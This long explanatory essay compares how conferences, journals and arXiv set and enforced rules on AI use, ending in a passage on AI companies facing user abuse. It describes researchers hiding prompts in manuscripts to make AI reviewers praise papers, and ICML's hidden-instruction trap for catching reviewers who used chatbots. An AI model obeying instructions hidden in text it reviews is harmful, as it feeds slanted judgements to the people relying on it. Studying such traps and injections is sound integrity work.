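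A disclosure box would have been a safer early rule. Many people might have lied, as Levine feared, but the honest answers would have given the IETF a minimum figure for AI use in drafts. APNIC's post raises the same concern, that without disclosure nobody would know whether models had written significant parts of formal documents.

Whether curl would have gained much by ending its bounty earlier depends on why the slop stopped. Reports began to get worse in late 2024, and the team dealt with them for more than a year before ending the bounty. Ending it a year earlier would have saved much of that work if the money was attracting bad reports, but little if the slop stopped because tools improved. Trying early still carried little risk for curl because it could easily reverse a decision, as it did within about a month of leaving HackerOne. The IETF can't reverse a formal policy so quickly,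 which is a good reason to wait before banning AI text, but a weaker one for not trying a temporary rule. The Credentials Community Group's chairs could take longer over specifications because their old bot ban still applied to the mailing list.

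## What happened when three AI conferences enforced their rules in different ways?

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. For their 2026 meetings, three of the largest, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), acted against people they believed had misused AI. The three share many authors and reviewers, and each had published a rule on AI before enforcing it, so they offer the closest comparison available. The comparison is imperfect because ICML enforced its rule against reviewers, NeurIPS mainly against authors, and ICLR against both.

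### The hidden prompts of July 2025

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to chatbots in manuscripts on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review. They used white text on a white page, or tiny letters, so that a chatbot would notice the instructions but a person wouldn't. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention.

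One researcher defended the practice as a way to catch "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin disagreed, because someone who only wanted to catch chatbot users could have told the chatbot to review a different paper. All 18 papers instead carried instructions that would help their authors. The evidence is mixed on how much they would have helped. In an earlier experiment that Lin cites, injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test the hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

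Shortly before its 2025 conference, ICML had no rule that mentioned hidden prompts. On 11 July the organisers added a statement to ICML's *Publication Ethics* that called hiding a prompt to get a favourable review scientific misconduct. ICML had banned its reviewers from using LLMs that year, so the prompts could only influence reviewers who were breaking the rules. The organisers considered this no excuse, since an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. They also said that hidden prompts meant to detect AI use by reviewers were acceptable.

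By then ICML had chosen its papers. The organisers found a handful of accepted papers with hidden prompts and left them in the programme. They reported the authors to the conference's board and oversight committee, but thought rejection "too severe" with the conference about a week away and travel probably booked. A government makes a similar choice when it protects houses on a flood plain once people have built them. There was also a fair argument for leniency, because nobody had told these authors the penalty in advance.

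Another conference was apparently stricter. An author quoted by Philosophy News said it rejected a submission for "scientific misconduct" over a hidden prompt, although none of its policies explicitly prohibited one. This is one person's account, but it illustrates the problem with applying a general conduct rule to a new trick. The organisers could act at once, but the author learned that the rule covered hidden prompts only from the rejection.

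Journals have since faced the same trick. Lin found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers in July 2025. By November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis had retracted one such paper after its authors confirmed inserting instructions for an AI reviewer, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026).

### ICLR used detectors only to sort cases

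ICLR said it based its 2026 policies "as much as possible" on its existing Code of Ethics. Authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of LLMs and were responsible for the results. These standards are broad, since somebody still has to decide how much help needs disclosing and how bad a review must be to count as misconduct.

The company behind Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, claimed that AI had written 21% of ICLR's reviews, or about 16,000. Saha, Juneja and colleagues warn in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) that this figure probably includes reviews that people wrote with only partial help from AI. But complaints about AI-written papers and reviews were widespread by 19 November 2025, when ICLR announced how it would respond. It would use detectors to flag suspicious papers for area chairs, the senior researchers who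 each oversee a batch of submissions. It would reject a paper only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference.

The organisers ran two detectors on the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could consider this when reporting poor reviews, much as they would if a review were only two lines long. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who had made sound judgements but used a model to help with the writing.

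They were stricter about invented references. Software searched for each paper's references in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so an area chair checked the flagged references and the programme chairs, who run the review process, checked them all again. At least three people looked at each paper before the conference rejected it, and the authors could appeal. As with Wikipedia's speedy deletions, the organisers only had to show that a reference was false, not that a chatbot had written it.

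It is hard to tell how much AI abuse the process caught, because the organisers didn't publish a separate figure for it. ICLR (2026) reported in its retrospective of 31 March that it had rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, or 4%, for violations of all kinds, and attributed the unusually high rate partly to invented references. In November, the organisers had promised to report on rejected papers and irresponsible reviewers "in a transparent manner", and had warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected. The only penalty for poor reviews in the retrospective is that reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly reported will leave the reviewer pool. The organisers may have rejected some reviewers' papers without mentioning it, but the public record doesn't show that they did.

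GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 300 ICLR submissions and listed 50 that contained invented references. If those 300 were typical, about 3,250 submissions would have had the same fault, more than four times the 779 that ICLR rejected for violations. But GPTZero predicted only hundreds, and it had an obvious interest in finding many. Human reviewers can miss such references, though. ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, rejected papers for invented references during its 2026 review and still found more than 100 accepted papers with the same problem in its final checks.

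During ICLR's discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Threats and attempts at collusion followed. The organisers froze the discussion, restored the earlier scores and assigned a new area chair to each paper. The policy relied on area chairs' judgement, but the new chairs had to catch up on papers they hadn't been following.

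### ICML hid two phrases in every paper

Reviewers under the stricter of ICML's two policies had agreed not to use LLMs, and ICML had warned that their own submissions might be rejected if they broke that agreement. The organisers didn't need anyone to judge whether a review sounded like a chatbot.

The organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any model that read it to include both phrases in the review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases.

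The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 = 14,449,915,000

so the chance that the organisers had chosen any particular pair is below one in ten billion. That isn't yet the chance of accusing an innocent reviewer, because a review written by a person may contain several of the phrases by coincidence. Suppose it contains eight. Eight phrases make 28 pairs, so the chance that one of them is the chosen pair is 28 in 14.4 billion. About 53,000 reviews came from people who had to follow the ban. If each contained eight phrases, the chance of wrongly flagging even one of them would be about 53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion, or 0.0001. That is also the figure that Agarwal and colleagues published. The eight is invented to show how the sum works, but it suggests that their figure is reasonable.

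The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. Their main argument is that a detector that looks for typical chatbot language may be right on average and still accuse the same innocent person every time, because that person happens to write like a chatbot. If organisers draw the phrase at random, without regard to the review, nobody's style can put them at much risk. When a single phrase is drawn from a list of W, a human review that contains k of the listed phrases has a k/W chance of containing the chosen one. This is true however the reviewer writes, and it requires no comparison with older reviews. Rao and colleagues also ran their test on more than ten thousand reviews of papers without hidden phrases, and it flagged none.

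The guarantee covers only reviewers who used both phrases by coincidence. A reviewer who noticed the hidden instruction and complained about it in the review would also have used them, so a person checked every flagged case.

ICML's chairs flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers and deleted them all. They removed 51 of these reviewers from the conference altogether because more than half of their reviews were flagged. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review other people's papers as a condition of submitting their own. The chairs rejected all 497 papers that these 398 had submitted as reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 had no such paper at stake and lost only their reviews, or at worst their place as reviewers. (The chairs had first announced that all 506 were reciprocal reviewers, and corrected this on 26 March.)

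The conference that had let a handful of cheats present their papers in July 2025 rejected 497 papers the following March. Timing surely explains part of the difference, since nobody had made travel plans by March. But the organisers also had a rule that people had agreed to and evidence that was hard to dispute, neither of which they had in 2025. This is the clearest case so far of an institution carrying out a threat when it would have been easier not to, because area chairs would need to replace the deleted reviews and the organisers expected some of the rejected authors to stop responding as reviewers.

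### Who escaped, and who paid

ICML caught only a minority of the people who broke the rule. Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously in July for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Of the 732 respondents who had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. The survey excluded anyone the conference had caught.

About 11,300 of ICML's 17,886 reviewers (63%) were under the ban. If 22.5% of those who weren't caught had used an LLM, that would be about 2,400 people in addition to the 506 caught, so ICML would have caught roughly one in six. The estimate is rough because only a small fraction of reviewers answered the survey, and those who had won awards for good reviewing were over-represented. Kim and colleagues corrected for the award-winners and got almost the same share, 23.3%.

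The trap could catch only reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and used its text. It would have missed some of those too, because most models in ICML's tests followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a proof and then wrote the review unaided broke the rule without leaving a trace. The method was also public for almost the whole review period, so anyone who had read about it could avoid it. The reviewers caught were therefore the careless ones, not necessarily those who had relied on AI most.

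The ban did change reviewers' behaviour. The organisers randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who had said either would suit them. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, which classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. Among reviewers who reported not using an LLM, 61.7% gave the policy as a reason. If Pangram was right, a model still helped with about half the reviews from people who had promised not to use one, so a rule can have an effect even when many people break it.

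The ban's effect on the papers is less clear. The organisers randomly switched 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the ban and accepted 27.0% of them, compared with 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive policy. Scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their length. The comparison could miss harm from chatbots, since many people under the ban used them anyway and an area chair can mistake fluent writing for insight. Still, the results suggest that the strongest argument for the ban was respect for authors who didn't want their unpublished work fed to a model. For 29.4% of papers, authors had asked that it not be.

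The penalty also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. If a reciprocal reviewer pasted in a single chatbot review, a paper they had written with four other people could be rejected. The chairs applied the same penalty however many reviews were flagged. ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions, so about 130 of the 497 rejected papers would have got in if they were of average quality.

This penalty can be defended. Under reciprocal reviewing, a group gets its paper reviewed in exchange for one member reviewing other papers, and that member hadn't kept to the bargain. Co-authors are also better placed than the organisers to ask a colleague how the reviewing is going. But a junior co-author can hardly inspect a professor's confidential reviews. Removing the reviewer from future conferences, or barring the reviewer's own submissions for a year, would have punished fewer bystanders but given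 research groups less reason to police themselves.

### NeurIPS chose its thresholds after seeing the scores

The NeurIPS position paper track publishes arguments about what machine-learning researchers ought to do. Its call for papers, issued before the deadline of 6 May 2026, required each paper to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. NeurIPS also asked authors to declare how they had used AI and warned that it might reject papers that broke the rule, but the call did not name a detector or a score for identifying them.

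The chairs then ran the submissions through Pangram, which splits a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability exceeds 0.75. A paper's score is the share of its windows flagged, so a paper with 18 of its 20 windows flagged scores 0.9. A flagged window may contain text by both a person and a model, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that AI wrote 90% of the words.

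Of 969 submissions, 273 had every window flagged. The chairs found this surprisingly high and worried that a small amount of AI text might cause a large window to be flagged, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. That reduced the share of papers scoring 0.9 or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. It also made the test easier to pass. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten whole papers, and three scored below 0.9 with the smaller windows, though all ten scored at least 0.7.

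On 2 June, NeurIPS (2026) published its decisions and the thresholds behind them.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | None | Rejection without ordinary appeal | 77 |
| 0.8 or more | An author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them above this score, or had another paper rejected | Rejection without ordinary appeal | 79 |
| 0.5 or more | The authors denied using AI or didn't declare it | Rejection without ordinary appeal | 22 |
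| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | Request for evidence | 123 |

In total, the chairs rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and asked for evidence on another 123, or 12.7%.

The post's figures seem to conflict. If 12.7% of papers scored 0.9 or more with the smaller windows, that is about 123 papers, but the decision table has only 77 in that row. The chairs may have counted the other 46 in the rows below because those papers also met one of the further conditions. Or the 12.7% may be a copying error, since it is also exactly the share of papers that received a request for evidence. NeurIPS doesn't explain the difference, which doesn't change the number of rejections but leaves unclear how many of them rested on a very high score.

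A rule fixed in advance needs a defined trigger, but NeurIPS had published only a broad standard, the word "substantially". The chairs turned that word into numerical thresholds when they already knew how many papers each threshold would catch. This is risky even if everyone is honest, because organisers who can see the results can settle on whatever total feels right, or add conditions that seemed irrelevant beforehand. Authors had no warning in the call that submitting several papers alone would count against them, or that a co-author's other rejected paper would.

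In this case the chairs seem to have used their discretion mostly to be lenient. With Pangram's default windows, a threshold of 0.9 would have caught about 414 papers, more than twice as many as the chairs rejected. About 300 papers scored at least 0.5 with the smaller windows and faced no action. A threshold fixed in April might well have been harsher, because nobody then expected such high scores.

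The conditions also rewarded honesty. A paper scoring 0.6 was safe if its authors had declared their use of AI, but not if they had denied it. At curl, people who admitted using AI risked a ban, and they soon stopped admitting it. NeurIPS authors learned of the incentive only after submitting, so they couldn't respond to it this time, but next year's authors can.

The 123 groups required to supply evidence had until 15 June to do so. The chairs wanted an online version history showing the paper before AI edited it, just after the heaviest AI edits, and as submitted. Authors also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. They could offer equivalent evidence if they had a good reason. The chairs argued that authors who use AI heavily should keep such records, because otherwise everyone else has to work out who used it responsibly.

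This burden was heavier than the one on Wikipedia, where people can recover a presumptively removed article by checking it against its sources. NeurIPS authors had to prove how they had written a paper weeks earlier. Someone who had worked in a single file on a laptop might have had nothing to show. Authors didn't get this chance for the 178 rejected papers, where the chairs thought the evidence was strongest, even though a version history might have been the only thing that could prove the detector wrong.

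NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published how many of the 123 papers survived, which would be the best available check on the detector. If most of the authors had produced convincing histories, the rejections just above the threshold would look doubtful too.

### How many of the 178 could be mistakes?

As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which took place before ChatGPT's release. None scored even 0.5. This is reassuring, but 159 papers can't rule out a small error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n papers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to take seriously any rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time, so the highest plausible rate is the one that solves

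(1 − p)¹⁵⁹ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.019, or 1.9%. If all 969 authors or groups of authors had written their papers themselves, a detector with that error rate would have wrongly flagged about 18.

The chairs also tested Pangram on human text edited by a model. They took ten passages of about 100 words and had a model edit them in several ways, including proofreading and light editing. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. By the same calculation, no flags in ten samples is consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. Repeating the test with different kinds of edits adds only limited evidence, because all of them started from the same ten passages.

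Neither test matches what NeurIPS did. The 159 old papers were tested with Pangram's default windows, but the chairs used 100-word windows to make their decisions. Smaller windows lower the scores of papers written by AI, but we can't infer from this how they affect the scores of papers written by people. The old papers also contained no AI editing, whereas the 2026 rule allowed authors to use a model to correct their English.

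Other studies help with both gaps. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged one, which puts its error rate on such text below about 0.11%, or roughly one paper in 969. The figure of 18 is therefore probably much too pessimistic for authors who used no AI at all.

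Authors who used a model to polish their own writing were at greater risk of being wrongly flagged. Saha and colleagues took reviews from 2017 and earlier, had models polish them without changing the content, and ran them through several detectors. One detector, Pangram, flagged none of the originals but labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated. Translation by a model caused similar errors, while light corrections like Grammarly's did not. These errors matter for authors who aren't confident in English, as they did on Wikipedia.

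But the 3% rate for reviews doesn't carry over to papers, because most of those reviews fitted into one window and a paper has many. If a polished paper has 50 windows and each has a 3% chance of a false flag, one or two flags are likely and 40 are practically impossible, provided that the errors are independent. Saha and colleagues point out that they may not be. An author whose natural style triggers a false flag on page one will probably trigger another on page nine. In that case most authors would be safe, but a few would score 0.8 or more every time, a problem that ICML's random phrases avoid. Saha and colleagues conclude that their results neither contradict nor confirm the NeurIPS decisions.

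According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator, a Reddit user ran the Pangram detector on papers by the track's chairs and got scores of 24% to 69%, but added that this didn't necessarily mean AI had written them. PulseAugur's account deserves little weight because it is a machine-written summary of one complaint. None of those scores alone would have led to rejection, but a paper at 69% could have been rejected if its authors had denied using AI.

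Most of the 178 rejections were probably correct. Innocent authors were probably rejected in a handful of cases rather than dozens, but nobody can say which. ICML could give its reviewers a calculated limit on the chance of a false accusation, whereas NeurIPS had only small tests on other people's writing.

In the study of 5,000 abstracts, the share of AI-rewritten text that Pangram missed also depended strongly on which version of a model rewrote it. Two authors who broke the NeurIPS rule in the same way could therefore have got different results because they used different chatbots. ICML's trap had some of this problem too, since models varied in how reliably they followed the hidden instruction.

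### Do traps corrode trust?

Later that summer, the NeurIPS organisers adopted ICML's method and hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who uploaded them to chatbots, which NeurIPS forbids. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers complained on social media. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that wouldn't solve peer review's bigger problems. She thought people blamed reviewers too readily because they were the visible point of failure.

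Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had led the ICML effort as the conference's scientific integrity chair. He replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and had identified hundreds of reviewers who were using AI against the rules. He also reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews copied from chatbots. Shah is not neutral, since he helped invent the method. But he also worked on the ICML survey, which showed how many people the method had missed, so he has not been hiding its weaknesses.

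Nobody seems to have measured reviewers' trust before and after a trap, so neither side can prove its point. Of the two conferences, only ICML had offered reviewers a permissive alternative to the ban, and being tested on a promise is less insulting if you were free not to make it. Authors also have to trust the process, and some had specifically asked ICML to keep their papers away from chatbots.

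The trap also caused a more visible problem, because reviewers could blame authors for the hidden text. Auer, who sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, saw the text in the first paper he reviewed and rejected the paper because he assumed that its authors had planted it. He reversed the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about the trap on Reddit. His assumption was natural after the scandal of July 2025. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who asked about the prompts not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who was sure the authors were guilty might not have asked.

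NeurIPS may also have weakened the method's best feature. The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as one of the hidden phrases, and Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases in every paper, the calculation behind ICML's 0.0001 doesn't apply, because it assumes that each paper's phrases are drawn at random from a huge list. Plenty of people write "the claims of the paper" without help from an AI. The committee declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the prompts less effective.

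In the ICML survey, several people praised the trap but thought it "already obsolete", because both reviewers and newer models could get around it. Many would rather hold reviewers responsible for whatever they sign, with severe penalties for bad or obviously machine-written reviews. That is roughly the policy ICLR had announced. New models don't make this policy obsolete, but it needs area chairs with the time to read more than 76,000 reviews closely enough to identify the bad ones, and organisers willing to impose the penalties they have threatened.

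## What did journals and arXiv gain and lose by writing stricter rules?

*Science*, the journal of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), banned AI-generated text in January 2023, three years before ICML's mass rejections. The AAAS dropped the ban in November 2023. arXiv, by contrast, has added four restrictions since October 2025.

### Science's ten-month ban

Becker's Hospital Review reported in *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say* that the ban covered text, figures, images and graphics from ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Breaking it would count as scientific misconduct, like altering an image. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief, thought the journals' rules already excluded such text because they required original work, and a chatbot's text was "plagiarized from ChatGPT". In *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*, Thorp (2023) also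 argued that people must express the results of science themselves because science is a human struggle with important questions.

Other publishers mostly asked for disclosure. Purdy compared publishers' policies in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* and found that only the Science journals forbade AI text. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) called their approach "black and white".

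On 16 November 2023, the AAAS abandoned what it now called its "very restrictive stance", according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Authors could now use AI to help write papers if they disclosed it in the cover letter and acknowledgements. edCentral reported that they also had to supply the full prompt and the tool's version. Reviewers still couldn't use LLMs, and AI-generated images still needed an editor's permission, according to slides published by the National Academies. In October 2026, authors still couldn't list an AI as an author, and what they had to disclose depended on how they had used it, according to Manusights' *Science AI Policy*. Most large publishers now permit AI use with disclosure, according to a guide by MIT Comm Lab (2023, updated November 2026).

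The ban on AI text lasted 294 days. The ban on AI authors and the principle that authors are responsible for their papers have lasted almost four years, perhaps because editors can apply both without detecting AI text. Within ten months, the AAAS went from treating a chatbot's text as plagiarism to accepting it with an acknowledgement, so the word "original" was much less clear about AI text than Thorp thought.

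The AAAS doesn't appear to have published a count of papers it rejected under the ban, so the ban's benefits are mostly a guess. Detectors were poor in 2023, as Stack Overflow's tests showed, so authors who ignored the ban ran little risk. It probably hurt honest authors more than dishonest ones, since honest authors gave up help with their English.

An early, sweeping rule doesn't always fail this quickly. Stack Overflow's equally broad ban is nearly two months older and still in force. It protected volunteers from thousands of bad answers, whereas *Science* already had editors to screen submissions. In 2025 they sent only 15% to peer reviewers, according to Manusights. The AAAS could therefore relax its rule without letting much bad work through. That may explain why only Stack Overflow's ban has lasted, but two cases can't establish it.

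### How arXiv replaced its moderators' discretion

arXiv has no peer reviewers to fall back on. Volunteer moderators screen submissions, and until recently they decided most hard cases as they saw fit.

| Date | Earlier practice | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Moderators could accept computer-science review articles and position papers | A journal or conference must have accepted them after peer review |
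| January 2026 | New authors needed only an academic email address | An existing arXiv author must endorse them |
| May 2026 | arXiv punished misconduct but had no standard penalty for careless AI use | One-year ban |
| October 2026 | Moderators restrained unusually frequent submitters | Two submissions a month for everyone |

In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced a rule on review articles that was officially a return to old policy. arXiv had never formally accepted such papers, as The Decoder reported, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. Chatbots greatly increased the work of deciding case by case. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, according to a 404 Media story that Poliverso reproduced.

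Gault (2026), also in 404 Media, describes the endorsement requirement as another step in arXiv's long fight against AI spam. Both this requirement and the rule on review articles rely on other people's judgement, so moderators can check for an endorsement or an acceptance without working out whether AI wrote the paper. But a review article that has to wait for a journal to accept it loses much of the benefit of a preprint, and newcomers may not know anyone who can endorse them.

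### A year's ban for not checking

In a May 2026 post on X, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer-science section, announced the one-year ban. It applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check a language model's output, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Authors may still use AI for drafting, editing and analysis, as The Next Web noted.

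Dietterich's examples, which 404 Media quoted, were invented references and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers from the author's experiments. These are close to the triggers in Wikipedia's G15, which removes the page, but arXiv's rule excludes the author. Dietterich justified the exclusion by arguing that arXiv "can't trust anything in the paper" after finding such evidence, and he asked in an interview with Nature what else these authors weren't checking.

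arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints, as CERN Courier (2026) reported. A moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban. Authors can appeal, Dietterich told 404 Media in remarks that TechYes (2026) reproduced.

The rules after the one-year suspension are less clear. Dietterich announced that authors could then post a paper only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted it, and he gave no end date for this condition. A post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day raised the concern that one overlooked error could bar someone from posting working papers for life. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that arXiv would impose the condition only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically lift it after three peer-reviewed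 papers. So arXiv fixed the penalty for the first year but kept discretion over what follows. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, pointed out that Dietterich had announced the penalty on X and not on a formal arXiv page, which makes such details harder for authors to find.

The ban applies to every author, because arXiv's Code of Conduct makes each of them fully responsible for the whole paper, as FlowingData (2026) reported. A ScienceAlert article objected that this doesn't suit modern research, where specialists trust colleagues to handle their own parts. arXiv makes an exception for teams of thousands. It lets the collaboration identify and punish whoever posted the paper without clearance, though arXiv may also suspend that person. People listed as authors without their consent aren't liable either.

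Neither exception helps an ordinary co-author who ran the experiments for a five-person paper and did not work on the bibliography. Such people lost particular papers under ICML's penalty, but arXiv's penalty can stop them from posting anything for a year.

### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that the ban might be impractical at arXiv's scale. Staff have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they save time by punishing only a few people, the rest have little reason to check their references.

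The best evidence on the size of the problem is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers checked 111 million references across four collections of papers. Some references couldn't be matched to a known work even before LLMs came into use, so the researchers measured how far that share had risen since. They estimated that arXiv papers contained 3,353 invented references in August 2025 alone, and that 78.8% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators.

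The share of arXiv papers with some unmatched references, but no more than a tenth of the list, rose by about 3.6 percentage points. That increase would amount to roughly 1,460 of the 40,363 papers submitted to arXiv in September 2026. If a moderator and a section chair together spent an hour on each, an invented but modest figure, reviewing them would take about 1,460 hours a month, not counting appeals.

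Software can help find papers with invented references, but it can't safely decide which papers to penalise. Zhao and colleagues' first automated search failed to match 4.9% of references, often because it had misread the title or the source wasn't academic. At that rate, a paper with 40 references would have about two unmatched ones even if none were invented. Further searches cut the number considerably, but the researchers still used the results to estimate totals, not to accuse particular papers.

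arXiv doesn't appear to have published how many people it has banned or how many appeals succeeded. Authors therefore can't tell how likely a ban is, which matters because Dietterich told Nature that arXiv was publicising the penalty to deter people.

Even a rarely used ban could save moderators time. Sigurðsson said on social media that its purpose was largely to stop newcomers and bad actors from "trying repeatedly". If a ban takes two hours to process and an ordinary submission takes half an hour to screen, banning someone who would have sent ten more papers that year saves three hours overall, but banning someone who would have sent two loses an hour. By this measure, the ban's value depends on whether a few prolific people send most of the bad papers.

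The evidence is mixed on whether a small number of people produce much of the AI slop. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Nature of "informal evidence" that they do. Zhao and colleagues reject that idea because they found invented references scattered thinly across many papers. Both could be right, since Zhao and colleagues looked at how the references were distributed among papers, and one person can write many papers.

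Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban because she saw it as aimed mainly at paper mills, companies that sell authorship of manuscripts. But many of those at risk of a ban are probably inexperienced researchers. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had invented references had 62% fewer earlier publications than senior authors on comparable papers, and about a third had none. Inexperienced researchers would also find it hardest to get a peer-reviewed paper accepted after the ban. The senior authors with invented references aren't necessarily occasional arXiv users, though, because by 2025 their output had caught up with the comparison group's.

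Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI help with peer review, objected that banned researchers would publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this was no reason for arXiv to host their work. His reply is fair, because the ban can protect arXiv's moderators even if it doesn't improve science as a whole.

### Two papers a month

arXiv can apply the cap that began on 1 October 2026 without evidence that an author was careless. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained on arXiv's behalf that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain people far above it. AI had put that limit in doubt. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that rejected papers count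 towards the cap, which gives authors some reason to check a paper before submitting it.

To apply the cap, arXiv only has to count each person's submissions. Moderators don't have to investigate anyone's methods, and arXiv accuses nobody of misconduct. But under the cap, arXiv treats a careful author's third paper exactly like a spammer's.

arXiv's author cap evidently didn't stop submissions from rising. In October, arXiv received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years.

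But the total is a poor test of the cap. Suppose 100 people had each been submitting ten papers a month. The cap would block 800 of their 1,000 papers, about 2% of September's total, and a month's normal growth would hide the difference. Yet those papers might have taken up a lot of moderators' time. Dietterich complained that a relatively small group of authors was doing this, and that other people's papers could be delayed for days or weeks as a result. A better test would be whether those delays have shortened, but arXiv doesn't seem to have published figures on them.

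If arXiv made no exceptions to its limit, at least 21,076 people must have submitted October's papers. So a handful of prolific authors can't account for most of the volume, unless they got colleagues to submit for them. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, because the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. A group of six can post twelve papers a month by taking turns, while someone working alone can post two.

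Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science on arXiv depend on how much time volunteers have. Someone who uses AI well and finishes three good papers in a month must hold one back. The cap also applies to every field, although submissions have grown unevenly. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category have grown more than sixfold since 2024. By contrast, paulgp found no deluge of economics papers, and found that machine-learning papers grew 18% a year both before and after 2024. However, capping only the busiest categories would tempt people to file their papers under others.

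Someone who posts one careless paper a month never reaches the cap, but can be banned if a paper contains an invented reference. Neither rule deals well with a paper that cites real works for claims they don't support. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checker and found none invented. Authors can therefore avoid the ban by switching to such tools, without reading any more of what they cite.

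The ban will probably catch fewer people as these tools spread. Sigurðsson acknowledged that arXiv's detection methods have a "short useful lifetime" because models improve and users adapt. The cap doesn't depend on models making mistakes, but a limit of two papers a month will be harder to defend if careful researchers can soon write three good ones. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

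## How did AI companies respond to the first serious abuse by their users?

arXiv can cap submissions without deciding whether any author has done wrong. An AI company that finds a user describing gun violence has to decide what the user means, and a mistake in either direction can do far more harm than a bad preprint. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025. Anthropic found spies using its model a few months later, and around New Year 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had to respond to people making sexualised images of real women and children. All three companies already forbade the conduct. They differed in what they did once they knew about it.

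### What OpenAI did in June 2025

Over several days, a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI employees debated the flagged account, and some saw the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. OpenAI only banned the account.

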